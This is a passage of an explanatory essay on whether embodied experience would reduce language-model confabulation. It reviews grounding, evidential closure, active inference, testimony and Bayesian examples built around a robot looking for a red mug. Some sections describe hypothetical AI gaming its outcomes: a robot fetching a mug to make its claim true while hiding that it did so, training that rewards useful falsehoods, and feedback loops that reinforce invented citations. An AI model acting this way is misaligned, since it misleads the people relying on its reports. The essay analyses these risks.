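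The team's later paper, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, and looked at individual people as well as averages. It tested whether each model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other. The models showed no such shortfall in 16 of the 28 comparisons on ratings not about a sense or movement (four models on seven ratings each), but in only 4 of the 24 for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of these sensory and movement results.

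*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) complicates the idea that more kinds of input lead to more human-like concepts. The researchers asked four OpenAI models to rate the perceptual strength of 3,611 words for six senses. Their benchmark was how well the average ratings of two random groups of ten people agreed. GPT-4 came close to the benchmark for vision (0.690 against 0.696), smell (0.574 against 0.562) and taste (0.474 for both), but fell short for hearing, touch and interoception.

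GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 on vision and touch, even though its ability to process sound and video as well as text and images should have helped. Its correlation for vision was only 0.439. Its ratings fell within the normal range of human disagreement for 73.7% of the words, compared with 82.9% for GPT-4. Lee and colleagues chose these two models because they seemed similar in size and design, but OpenAI has not published those details, so other differences may explain the result.

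The smell results are the most striking because none of these models had ever smelled anything. People's descriptions of coffee and roses evidently contain much of what a model needs to rate the words, although the benchmark is also easier to reach because people agree less about smells. Rating the words well does not prove that a model represents smells as people do, and Lee and colleagues note that even people can sometimes answer such questions from associations between words. All the models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

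A model that represents grip or balance poorly might make more mistakes when it explains how to carry a full mug, but neither team measured false statements. Even a model that rated "mug" exactly as people do would have no information about a particular kitchen.

### From knowing a meaning to knowing a fact

Someone who understands "There is a red mug in the kitchen" knows what would make the sentence true, but they need evidence about the kitchen to know whether it is true. Arguments for embodied learning often omit this need for evidence. Bouyamourn (2023) addresses it in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* with a condition called evidential closure, under which a system should say only what it has evidence for, or a paraphrase of it.

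Bouyamourn first shows that ordinary language models do not meet this condition. A model chooses its sentence by how probable it is given the training text and the prompt. If neither contains any information about this kitchen, the model will give the same answer whether or not there is a red mug, so any definite answer will be false in one of the two cases.

Training only on true sentences would not prevent confabulation. If the training text truthfully says "The blue mug is in the kitchen" and "The red kettle is in the kitchen", a model might combine them into "The red mug is in the kitchen", which resembles both sentences but does not mean the same as either. Language models are useful because they can produce new sentences, but this ability also lets them make claims that their training text does not support.

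The proof keeps the training text the same while the facts change. This is realistic for the mug but less so for a capital city, because if France had a different capital, people would have written different books. Text can therefore be good evidence even though the model never observes whether a sentence is true. Bouyamourn concludes only that false statements are always possible and, unlike Kalai and colleagues, who derive a bound, does not estimate how often they occur.

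Bouyamourn calls a system that meets the condition "faithful", and also "factual" if its evidence is correct. The robot that mistakes a red bowl for a mug is faithful but not factual.

To make a language model faithful, Bouyamourn adds a filter to it:

weight of a sentence ℓ = f(ℓ | C, P) × I{ℓ ∈ Ê}

Here f is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, given its training text C and the prompt P. The evidence set Ê contains every sentence the system has evidence for, plus paraphrases of those sentences. I is 1 if the sentence is in Ê and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model assigns "There's a red mug next to the sink" a probability of 0.6 and "There's a blue mug on the shelf" a probability of 0.1. If the robot's camera shows only the blue mug on the shelf, the first sentence gets a weight of 0 despite its higher probability, and the second keeps its 0.1.

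Bouyamourn calls the practical version of this "Learn-Babble-Prune". The system collects evidence and learns paraphrases, generates an answer with the language model, then checks that answer against the evidence set. If the answer isn't in the set, the system prints "I don't know". Bouyamourn offers this as a conceptual framework and concedes that generating answers only to reject them is inefficient.

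#### What perception adds to the evidence

If the evidence comes from a camera, the system has to learn what is in front of it, which words describe that scene, and which other sentences mean the same thing. Each can go wrong separately. The system might take a bowl for a mug, see the mug correctly but call it a "jug", or wrongly treat "mug" and "glass" as synonyms. The link between words and perception matters for the second task, choosing the right words for a scene. Without it, the system couldn't use what it sees to answer a question in English, even if it saw the scene perfectly.

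If the evidence is an encyclopaedia, a model only has to learn paraphrases of it. Bouyamourn observes that the encyclopaedia's writers have already looked at the world and described what they found. Truthful language therefore depends on perception at some point, but the perception need not be the speaker's own. A text-trained model with a reliable reference work could satisfy the condition for the boiling point of water as well as a robot could. If nobody has described the contents of a shelf, however, a person or a sensor has to observe them first.

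The condition limits a faithful system to saying what its evidence covers. Taken literally, it also rules out conclusions drawn from several observations together. "There is no red mug in the kitchen" is not a paraphrase of "There's a blue mug on the shelf", or of any other single observation from a robot's camera. The robot can conclude it only by combining many observations and knowing that it has looked everywhere. Bouyamourn treats each sentence as referring to one fact and leaves such combinations to future work. A household robot would need some way of reasoning from its evidence, and each inference could introduce an error.

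### Grounding at second hand

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, published in December 2025, also compares what a model says with what the evidence supports, but it attributes models' failures to a lack of grounding. It rejects Mollo and Millière's argument that a model's words can refer to things in the world. It argues that even if some state inside a model tracks a feature of the world, it does so only because people had already connected their words with that feature. A person can check the sentence "snow is white" by looking at snow, but a text-trained model has only the sentence.

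Whether such a second-hand connection counts as the model's own matters for a theory of meaning, but settling that question would not give the model any evidence about the mug.

The paper says a model hallucinates if it makes any claim that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable written sources. If someone asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" passes although it leaves out water, but "light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails because it adds soil. A refusal to answer always passes because it makes no claims. This definition is broader than confabulation, since even a true statement can fail. For example, when a customer service chatbot for the payments company Klarna answered a programming question, the answer counted as a hallucination because the company's documents did not support it.

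*A Categorical Analysis* concludes that hallucinations are unavoidable because a model without grounding cannot distinguish a plausible claim from a true one. Its definition of hallucination does not support a conclusion that strong. The framework includes people's direct experience of the world, but explicitly gives it no role in the analysis of hallucination. Instead, a person reading reliable sources sets the standard. A system could meet that standard without any experience of the world if it restated those sources accurately and otherwise declined to answer. The paper describes a system that comes close, which restricts a language model's answers to what a trusted collection of documents supports. A lack of grounding explains why text-trained models depend on what people have written, but it does not explain why they make claims that those writings don't support.

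The paper's objection that robots only process representations of sensor data likewise concerns grounding, not evidence. If a robot's camera shows every shelf and cupboard in the kitchen and the only mug is blue, the robot has the evidence it needs to answer correctly about the mug's color, whether or not its words count as grounded.

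## Testing expectations by acting

A robot can get the evidence it needs about the red mug by going to look at every shelf, but it must then use what it sees to correct its expectations. The case for embodied learning relies on this kind of correction. A text-trained model usually gets none, because its training doesn't check whether there was a mug.

### Two looks at a shelf

Suppose that 80% of kitchens like this one contain a red mug. With no evidence about this kitchen, both systems should give the mug a probability of 0.8. The robot then looks. It sees a red mug 90% of the time when one is there and mistakenly reports one 5% of the time when there is none.

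This time it sees no mug. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares the two ways this could have happened. The chance that a mug is there and the robot missed it is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance that there is no mug and the robot correctly saw none is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The new probability of a mug is therefore:

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.19) ≈ 0.30

If the robot looks again and still sees nothing, the same calculation, starting from 0.30, gives about 0.04. The text-trained model has made no observation, so its probability stays at 0.8.

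A model that expressed that 0.8 as "Probably, most kitchens like that have one" would be well calibrated. It confabulates only when it turns the 0.8 into "Yes, on the shelf next to the sink". In 100 such kitchens, a model that always said "yes" would be wrong 20 times. A robot that looked once and reported what it saw would be wrong 9 times, and one that looked again whenever it found nothing would be wrong about 3 times, in both cases because it misperceived what was there.

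The first look leaves the robot less sure of its best answer. It was 80% confident that there was a mug, and is now only 70% confident that there is none. A wrong answer carries a 3-point penalty, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 75%, so the robot should admit doubt or look again. After a second empty look, it is 96% confident and can answer "no".

These figures assume the two looks are independent. If a kettle hides the mug and the robot looks twice from the same spot, the second look adds almost no information and the probability should stay near 0.30. The robot has to move to see behind the kettle. A single photograph could also have lowered the text-trained model's probability to 0.30, but the model could not have chosen a better viewpoint.

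A robot can also keep a strong expectation despite good evidence against it. If its language prior gave the mug a probability of 0.999, two looks that found no mug would lower it only to 0.92, and it would take four to bring it close to 0.1. Having a body therefore does not help much if the robot's language model assigns far too high a probability to what it expects in a kitchen.

### Active inference

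Many of the researchers who emphasise this kind of correction draw on active inference, a neuroscience theory that perceiving, learning and acting all reduce the mismatch between what an organism expects to sense and what it does sense. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) set out its mathematics in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*. They assume that an agent has a generative model, which represents how hidden states of the world cause sensations. For example, an agent that feels warmth (an observation) has to infer the temperature of whatever is warming it (a hidden state). In the kitchen, the camera image is the observation, and whether the mug is there is the hidden state.

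The agent's beliefs change so as to lower a quantity called variational free energy. *The Criticality of Consciousness* gives the formula for one hidden state and one observation:

F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

Free energy is complexity minus accuracy. The hidden state is s (mug or no mug), and the observation is o (an empty shelf). The robot assigns the two states probabilities p(s) before it looks and q(s) afterwards. The term p(o | s) is the probability of seeing an empty shelf if s were the true state.

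Complexity measures how much the robot's belief has changed. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each state's new probability to its old one. If the belief has not changed, complexity is zero. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* describes it as the degree to which one "changes one's mind".

Accuracy measures how well the new belief explains the observation. It is the average logarithm of p(o | s), again weighted by the new probabilities. Its highest possible value is zero, which means the robot would have been certain to see what it saw. Minimising complexity minus accuracy therefore favours a belief that explains the observation without changing more than it has to.

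The table applies the formula to three ways the robot could respond to its first empty look.

| New probability of a mug | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (belief unchanged) | 0 | −1.85 | 1.85 |
| 0.296 (Bayes' rule) | 0.59 | −0.72 | 1.31 |
| 0 (certain there is no mug) | 1.61 | −0.05 | 1.66 |

If the robot keeps its belief at 0.8, that belief fits the empty shelf poorly. If it jumps to certainty, its belief fits the shelf well but changes too much after a single look. Updating by Bayes' rule gives the lowest free energy. A robot that reports a mug because its language prior overrides its camera is behaving as in the first row.

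The minimum of 1.31 is also the "surprise" of the observation, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The robot had a 27% chance of seeing no mug, so the surprise is −ln 0.27. Free energy can never be lower than surprise, and it equals surprise only when the belief matches Bayes' rule. This makes free energy useful for problems with more than two possibilities. Applying Bayes' rule exactly to a whole kitchen would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible arrangement of its contents, which soon becomes impossible. An agent can instead adjust its belief in small steps that lower free energy, which brings it close to the answer Bayes' rule would give.

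Da Costa and colleagues separate perception, which revises beliefs about the current situation, from slower learning, which revises the model itself. The robot can correct its belief about one kitchen by looking at the shelf twice, but it needs to visit many kitchens to correct its general expectation of 0.8 for a red mug. Suppose that expectation has the weight of ten kitchens, eight of them with a red mug. If the robot then finds a red mug in only two of the next ten homes it visits, the total becomes ten mugs in 20 kitchens, and its expectation for the next kitchen falls to 0.5.

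An agent chooses between actions using a related quantity, expected free energy, which scores each course of action by its likely results. One reason to act is to gain information. The robot starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the mug, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Looking at the shelf removes 0.41 bits on average, while looking out of the window removes none. In their 2026 paper on embodied AI, Pezzulo and colleagues argue that brains continually estimate how informative an action will be. They think a generative AI system must similarly estimate the gaps in its own knowledge if it is to seek out useful experiences and calibrate its confidence.

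Da Costa and colleagues derive active inference, as a principle, from assumptions about systems that persist over time. They treat the idea that brains carry it out in a particular way as a separate hypothesis. Neither the principle nor the hypothesis predicts how often a speaker will make false statements. Researchers have trained robots on the principle, but these robots have learned very little language so far.

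### What acting adds to watching

Language models also learn from prediction errors, but their errors are in predicting the next word of a text. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) therefore compares training to perception, with text as the sensory input.

Kulveit and colleagues ask the reader to imagine sensing nothing except overheard conversations, which jump every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. Someone describes a woman drawing her sword and calling for the death of heretics. This could be history, a fantasy story or a video game, and a listener who has to predict the next words must keep all three possibilities open. To this listener, invented worlds would seem as real as current affairs. They conclude that some hallucinations are to be expected from a system trained this way. People also predict what they will sense, but they do so from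 one place at one time, and they keep correcting their predictions against what they sense there.

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generating meaning* that passive training also leaves out action. Living things have to predict the results of their own actions, and when they act, they intervene in the world in ways that "constantly put their best models to the test". The article calls this testing essential to genuine understanding.

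Acting can reveal things that watching does not. Suppose a system learns from videos in which people always handle thin china cups gently and no cup ever breaks. The system cannot tell whether thin cups are fragile or people are just gentle out of politeness, because everyone in the videos is too careful to show what rougher handling would do. A robot that squeezes a thin cup a little harder will find out.

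In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) similarly argue that agents who act can work out causes instead of just learning which things occur together. They also give the main counterargument, that a sufficiently large and varied dataset might already contain every case that matters, including video of a thin cup breaking. Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) likewise stop short of claiming that acting is essential. They say nobody knows whether passive training will reach a fundamental limit, and active and passive learners might even arrive at similar representations of some subjects, such as space.

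*Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein placed pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten controlled the carousel's movement while the other only watched, and both received the same visual input. Only the active kitten developed normal vision. The experiment shows that acting can matter for the development of sight even when the sensory data are the same, but it does not show that a neural network trained on recordings would have a similar deficit or make more false statements.

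To learn from its actions, a learner also has to know which changes it caused. In many animals, the brain does this by using a copy of each movement command to predict and cancel the sensations the movement will produce. The sensations that remain are more likely to come from the outside world. Kulveit and colleagues say a language model has no equivalent separation, because its output joins its input. After a model writes that the mug is next to the sink, it predicts its next sentence partly from that one, and it may go on to describe the handle. They compare this to a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. They suggest marking a model's words separately from the user's, which would not require a body.

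*Predictive Minds* also replies directly to *Generating meaning*, which appeared online in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues deny that language models are passive in any deep sense. The models' words end up on web pages, in plans that people carry out and in the inputs of other software, but the models mostly lack a way to perceive the effects. In 2023 developers trained a new generation about once a year, and few of the previous generation's effects were reflected in its training. Kulveit and colleagues call this an open loop and expect it to close, which might remove most of the difference between language models and living things.

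If they are right, the correction comes from the closed loop, not from having a body. A program that runs code and reads the error message is also in a closed loop. But a loop can correct only statements about the things in it, and error messages contain no information about the mug.

### Paying for mistakes

A robot that can check a statement by looking might still not do so. Paolo and colleagues argue that language models lack the ability to "care about the truth", and that the two main symptoms are confabulation and the difficulty of aligning the models with what people want. They consider human feedback, fine-tuning and better prompts valuable but superficial remedies. They propose agents that prioritize their own continued existence and their ties with people, and that learn the value of truth because errors threaten both. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point when they say that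 people learn to admit uncertainty in the "school of hard knocks".

A penalty for errors can make a robot check before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and going to look subtracts 0.3 points for the time and battery power used. The robot can answer "yes" from the hall, or go to the kitchen and look, then look again if it finds nothing the first time.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering from the hall | Average score for looking first |
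|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

The robot scores higher by staying in the hall and guessing if errors carry no penalty, but by looking if each error loses 3 points. A robot trained with the penalty would learn to doubt its first impression.

However, nothing in the table requires a body. Developers can impose the same penalty on a text-trained model, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Pezzulo and colleagues explain that living things get signals of success and failure from regulating energy, temperature and other bodily needs, without an outside trainer. A defender of embodiment might argue that real stakes come from within in this way, but a robot's stakes would be partly imposed too, because its designers decide how much a flat battery matters to it. Paolo and colleagues themselves define embodiment broadly enough to include a network router that learns from the traffic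 it controls. Their paper proposes research and does not test whether stakes reduce confabulation.

The consequences of a mistake must also reach the system that made it. Suppose the robot answers "yes" from the hall, and its owner walks to the kitchen, finds no mug and drinks from a glass instead. The robot has a body and its error had a consequence, but only for the owner, so the robot learned nothing. Even consequences for the speaker are not always enough, since some people with brain injuries keep confabulating when it harms them.

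#### Useful statements and true ones

Training on consequences rewards statements that work out well, even when they are false. Suppose the robot has looked once without finding the mug and puts the probability that it is there at 0.30. If the robot wrongly says "yes", its owner wastes a short walk, a penalty of 1 point. If it wrongly says "no", its owner goes out and buys a mug they already have, a penalty of 10 points. The average penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points for saying "yes" and 0.3 × 10 = 3 points for saying "no". Training on these penalties would teach the robot to say "yes", although "no" is more than twice as likely to be true.

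The robot could avoid the conflict by saying, "I didn't see one, but it's worth checking," which is honest and useful. But it will learn to say this only if its training allows such answers and rewards them at least as well as a plain "yes".

The same problem affects what a learner believes, as supporters of active inference accept. *Shared worlds, shared minds* describes the brain's main task as building a model that supports successful interaction, "not necessarily a high-fidelity map of the world". The 2026 paper gives the example of *C. elegans*, a worm with fewer than 400 neurons. Most of the variation in its neural activity reflects the sequence of its movements, so its model mainly represents what the worm can do. This is enough for the worm, but a system that answers questions about the world needs more than a model of its own movements.

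Paolo and colleagues unintentionally supply a stronger example when they describe social media recommendation systems as closer to embodiment than language models are. These systems learn almost entirely by interacting with people, try out new content to discover what each person likes, and depend on the results for their survival as products, so they have both a closed loop and something at stake. But their goal is to hold people's attention, and Paolo and colleagues concede that the systems can promote addictive behaviour and harmful content. A false story that keeps people watching serves that goal as well as a true one, so having something at stake teaches a system to favour truth only when its success depends on truth.

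### Making the prediction come true

A robot that expected a red mug on a shelf and found none can lower its expectation, or it can fetch a red mug from the dining room and put it on the shelf. Under the robot's original expectations, seeing an empty shelf has a surprise of 1.31, while seeing a red mug has a surprise of 0.31. Moving the mug therefore removes most of the error without changing the robot's beliefs.

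Active inference includes this option by design. In *Deep Active Inference* (2017), an artificial agent lowers its free energy by changing what it believes, through perception, and what it observes, through action. Its actions raise the accuracy term in the free energy formula by bringing observations into line with the agent's model.

Living things need to be able to act to make their expectations come true. Da Costa and colleagues explain that agents can have an "optimism bias", meaning that their models treat preferred sensations as more likely. A person, in effect, expects a body temperature of about 37°C, and when it gets cold they put on a coat instead of lowering that expectation. But an agent that represents preferences this way may report a preference as a fact when it answers questions. For example, if a robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to there being a mug in a kitchen, that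 number could reflect what it has learned about kitchens or a preference for well-stocked ones.

Kulveit applied the argument to language models in an April 2023 blog post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, and in *Predictive Minds*. Training lowers a model's prediction error on text, at present mostly by improving its predictions. The model's answers change what people write, and some of that writing becomes training text for later models. If this feedback loop becomes faster and carries more data, training can also favour whatever made the text itself easier to predict. This could happen if developers trained a model on an earlier model's text, on its conversations with users, or continuously on users' responses.

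In the post's example, a model produces a very good explanation of a mathematical formula. Many people learn it from the model and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on these, which reinforces the computation that produced the explanation. The model and the world thus each change to match the other more closely, and this doesn't require the model to want anything. The post calls its predictions about the effects of a closed loop "speculative", and neither it nor *Predictive Minds* tests them experimentally.

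The same process could also reinforce a falsehood. Suppose a model invents an article, and people copy the reference into web pages and bibliographies. If later training text contains the reference, a model that produces it is predicting that text correctly, even though the article still does not exist. A robot that says a mug is on the shelf can make the statement true by putting it there, but feedback that comes only through what people write can make a false statement look better supported without making it true.

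One comment on the post points out that a predictor whose outputs never affect what it has to predict is blind to consequences. It gets no correction from the world, but it also has no incentive to change the world to suit its predictions. Letting its outputs affect what it has to predict introduces both the correction and the incentive, so there is a trade-off.

A true statement can also mislead if the speaker made it true. The owner may have asked about the red mug to find out whether a guest had returned it. If the robot fetches another red mug and then answers "yes", its answer is true but conceals whether the guest returned the original. Other cases would be harder to notice. A robot that expects its owner to drink tea in the afternoon might make only tea, and each cup the owner accepts would then seem to confirm the expectation.

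A robot that kept track of its own actions could answer, "There wasn't one, so I put one there." To encourage such answers, its trainers could record the state of the kitchen when the owner asks the question, in a form the robot cannot change. If they graded each answer against that record, moving the mug would not improve the robot's grade.

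## Facts that no single learner can check

A body lets a learner tie words to what it perceives and test its expectations by acting, but only for things within its reach, such as a kitchen shelf. Many well-known confabulations concern facts beyond that reach, such as strangers' birthdays, citations, court cases and biographies. A robot could handle mugs for years without learning when Adam Kalai was born, and it would have to ask him even if they met.

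People are in the same position, since they know even their own birthdays only from being told. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that most philosophers consider testimony an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only way to know as much as people think they know. A person who correctly states a stranger's birthday relies on the same kind of evidence as a text-trained model, and having a body doesn't explain why the person is right.

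Citations are a partial exception. A robot could go to a library to see whether an article exists, although a text-trained model could search the catalogue instead. If the article reports a clinical trial, both would have to trust the results.

### How grounding spreads

Defenders of embodied learning can reply that a learner does not need direct experience of everything it talks about. In Harnad's 1990 example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could in principle identify a zebra the first time they see one. "Zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and can then be used to describe other things.

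In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) calls learning a word's meaning from a description indirect grounding. It works only if the learner has already grounded the words in the description, so he argues that a text-trained model has neither direct nor indirect grounding. The model's definitions can still ground new words for its users, as a dictionary's can, because the users already know what the other words refer to.

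Harnad and his colleagues call learning a category by trial and error "toil" and learning it from someone else's description "theft", although the person who describes it loses nothing. *On the Virtues of Theft Over Honest Toil*, a 1996 conference paper, says that "it cannot be linguistic theft all the way down", meaning that not every category can be learned from description.

Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, tested the zebra example on ten small neural networks. The networks first learned from pictures to name horses, turtles, stripes and spots. They then learned two new names from words alone, "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes", and the made-up "sportoise" from "turtle" and "spots". Finally, they saw striped horses and spotted turtles for the first time. Eight of the ten correctly named at least half of the pictures of each animal. None of ten control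 networks, which had not learned the basic names from pictures, did so.

The paper gives overall success rates of 83% for the main group and 7% for the controls. The 7% does not match the paper's table, in which the controls correctly named an average of 61% of the striped horses and 10% of the spotted turtles. The difference between the groups was therefore probably smaller than 76 percentage points.

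*The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, by Cangelosi and Harnad, compares two ways of learning in a simulated world of mushrooms. All the foragers learned by trial and error to eat mushrooms with black-spotted tops and to mark the location of those with dark stalks. Mushrooms with both features also required returning to the same place later. "Toilers" learned which mushrooms to return to from the mushrooms' features, and "thieves" learned it from other foragers' calls. The best thieves correctly returned to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, compared with 44.1 for the best toilers. When a population started with equal numbers of each and the most successful foragers reproduced, thieves completely replaced toilers in fewer than ten generations.

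The thieves, however, received corrective feedback on their own actions as well as hearsay. Someone who reads a stranger's birthday normally gets no such feedback. Cangelosi and Harnad didn't vary how truthful the calls were, so their result shows that accurate descriptions are useful, but not how a learner could recognise inaccurate ones.

### How few words need direct experience

If a learner can ground new words through descriptions, it might need direct experience of only a small part of its vocabulary. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) estimated how small that part could be.

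Researchers have treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. Such networks contain circles. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", a reader who knows neither word can't learn either from the dictionary, but a reader who has learned one in some other way can work out the other. A starting vocabulary is enough to work out all the other words if it includes at least one word from every circle, however long.

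To find the smallest such vocabulary, the researchers first removed every word that appeared in no definition. Some of the remaining words had been used only to define the removed ones, so the researchers repeated the step until they could remove no more. They called what remained the kernel and searched it for the smallest sufficient set.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Words in the kernel | Smallest starting vocabulary |
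|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | about 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | about 1,396 |

The starting vocabulary is at most about 1.5% of the words in each dictionary. The smallest possible set is so hard to find that the figures for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum. Each dictionary also has a huge number of starting vocabularies of the same size, so learners do not all have to ground the same words.

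These figures show what is possible in principle. The analysis included only the most common meaning of each word and ignored grammar. Definitions are also approximate. The paper's example for an apple, "a round, red fruit", also fits a cherry. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think people almost certainly do not learn one such set from experience and everything else from definitions. They expect people to combine experience with description throughout their lives. No definition can replace experience for words that name new sensations, such as the colour ochre.

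Indirect grounding also offers an answer to the common objection that nobody can point to what an abstract word like "democracy" means. A learner could understand the word through a definition, as long as the words in it eventually lead back to experience. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues give the example of the German word "Schadenfreude", which an English speaker can learn from the definition "glee at another's misfortune". The speaker has already learned "glee" by seeing people who were gleeful and people who were not. Their network analysis did not test how much of an abstract word's meaning a reader gets from its definition.

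### Meaning spreads but truth does not

A robot that knows a few hundred well-chosen words might therefore learn to understand a sentence about a stranger's birthday, but it would still need to know whether the sentence was true.

A learner that has grounded "horse" and "horn" can understand the sentence "A horse with a horn lives in Scotland" and could recognise the animal if it met one, but neither ability is evidence that the animal exists. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues describe a more extreme case, the "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. They consider its definition just as well grounded as that of "apple", although nobody could ever observe one.

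Harnad notes that words have referents, but only propositions can be true or false. A description of a zebra lets a learner recognise one, but does not tell it whether there are any in Scotland. The neural networks learned "sportoise", the word for a spotted turtle, at least as well as "zebra", and nine of the ten named every spotted turtle correctly. If the researchers had paired "zebra" with "horse" and "spots", the networks would presumably have learned this false description equally well and looked for spotted horses. Cangelosi and colleagues acknowledge that, outside a simulation, such descriptions have to come from someone who already knows which things are which.

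A mistaken description can be dangerous. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues imagine a starving person who must choose between edible mushrooms and similar-looking poisonous ones. A warning that the striped grey ones are poisonous could save that person's life. But if the speaker has confused the two kinds, the listener will understand the warning and eat the poisonous ones.

People can learn a word from direct experience and still hold false beliefs about what it refers to. In an example Harnad borrows from the philosopher Saul Kripke, people first apply the word "gold" to fool's gold, a different mineral that looks like it. Harnad argues that the word would still be grounded, because its users would have been trying to pick out real gold and could later correct their mistake. They would have been wrong every time they pointed at a sample and called it gold until then.

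The same is true of the three wrong dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday. An embodied learner could ground the words in "He was born on 3 July" as well as it could ground those in the correct answer. Understanding birth and calendars might help it reject 31 June, or a birth date earlier than the mother's, but every ordinary date in the year would remain possible. A learner that knows what "birthday" means can work out that Kalai has one, but not when it is, because definitions describe kinds of things and his birthday is a fact about one person. The single-occurrence bound applies to arbitrary facts like this.

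### What justifies believing what one is told

If embodied experience helps with these facts at all, it must do so through something other than the meanings of words. It might teach a learner to ask how it knows something, keep track of who said what, and notice when it has no source.

Philosophers have long debated when a listener is justified in believing what someone says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes three main positions. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. Hybrid views combine parts of both, for example by requiring positive reasons of adults but not of young children.

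Some reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Critics reply that nobody has the time or resources to check enough history, medicine and biology to establish this. Other reductionists require evidence only that a particular speaker is reliable on a particular occasion. In the encyclopedia's example, a friend says he has a new puppy. Whenever he has said this before, you could go to his home and see the puppy, so you have reason to believe him this time without looking.

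A robot could build up the same kind of evidence. If it has checked 50 of its owner's statements about where mugs are and found 48 correct, it has good reason to believe the next one without checking it. But the owner's record may not support statements on other subjects. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker objects to treating all testimony alike, since people may be very reliable about their own taste in music and much less so about politics. A good record on mugs is therefore weak evidence that the owner is right about strangers' birthdays. Philosophers also disagree about how well people can detect false testimony, and some cite social psychology research suggesting that people are poor at it.

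On the non-reductionist view, a robot can believe its owner even if it has never checked anything the owner said. Some non-reductionists add that listeners must watch for reasons to doubt. A learner that has often found statements to be false might be better at this. Critics say the view permits gullibility, since it seems to allow someone to believe an anonymous blogger just because they have no reason not to.

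All three positions concern statements that someone has made, so none of them justifies an invented birthday as testimony. To avoid this kind of confabulation, a speaker has to distinguish "Someone told me it was 3 July" from "3 July sounds right".

It may matter less whether the speaker personally grasps the fact. Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's case of a creationist teacher who gives accurate lessons on evolution without believing them. The case is meant to show that pupils can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it, though critics dispute whether it does. If it does, a text-trained model that accurately repeated a register of births might also pass on knowledge, even if it knew nothing itself.

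### Whether a habit of checking transfers

An embodied learner makes each observation at a particular time and place, and could store both with the observation. It could record testimony the same way, as in "The owner told me on Monday." When asked for a stranger's birthday, it could search these records, find nothing and say that it doesn't know.

A language model can learn to predict the next word without recording where it learned each fact. A date that it read in a reliable biography and a date that merely fits the sentence can both be likely continuations. However, recording sources does not require a body, since developers could store each text with its origin. A robot that uses a language model trained on text also acquires whatever that model learned without a record of its source.

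A robot could still learn from experience to notice when it has no evidence. If its trainers ask what is in a cupboard, sometimes lock it, and penalise wrong answers, the robot can learn to say "I couldn't look" instead of guessing. This habit might carry over to questions such as a stranger's birthday, which the robot also has no way to check.

But the robot might have learned either never to give an answer without a source or never to say what is in a cupboard without looking inside. Both rules produce the same behaviour in the kitchen, but only the first, more general rule would stop the robot from inventing a birthday. Training with many kinds of unanswerable questions, such as questions about cupboards, absent guests or letters the robot hasn't read, might favour the general rule, because a separate rule for each kind would be harder to learn.

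A penalty for errors would also discourage the robot from guessing birthdays, since a random date is almost always wrong. But the robot is penalized only if somebody who knows the date checks its answer. If it bakes a cake for a guest on the wrong day, the guest will probably correct it. If it invents a court case or gives a wrong birthday for someone it will never meet, it receives no penalty unless somebody checks. In each case, the robot depends on other people for the correction, and they could correct a text-trained model in the same way.

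Cangelosi and Harnad's foragers could not show whether a habit of checking transfers to facts a learner cannot check, because they had calls for eating, marking and returning but none for "I don't know". A more direct test would train two copies of the same learner on household questions, with the same penalties for errors, and let only one of them look before it answers. The researchers would then tell both copies some strangers' birthdays and ask for those birthdays and for others they had not been told. If the habit transfers, the copy that could look should say "I don't know" more often than the other copy when asked for the birthdays it was not told, while still giving the ones it was told.

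## What people show: embodied speakers who confabulate and blind speakers who know colours

People are the best available test of the argument for embodied learning, because they are the only fluent speakers who have learned language through a body. They still confabulate, so embodied learning is not enough to prevent confabulation. People blind from birth also know a fair amount about colour, which shows that people can know what things look like without seeing them. A weaker version of the argument is still consistent with both findings.

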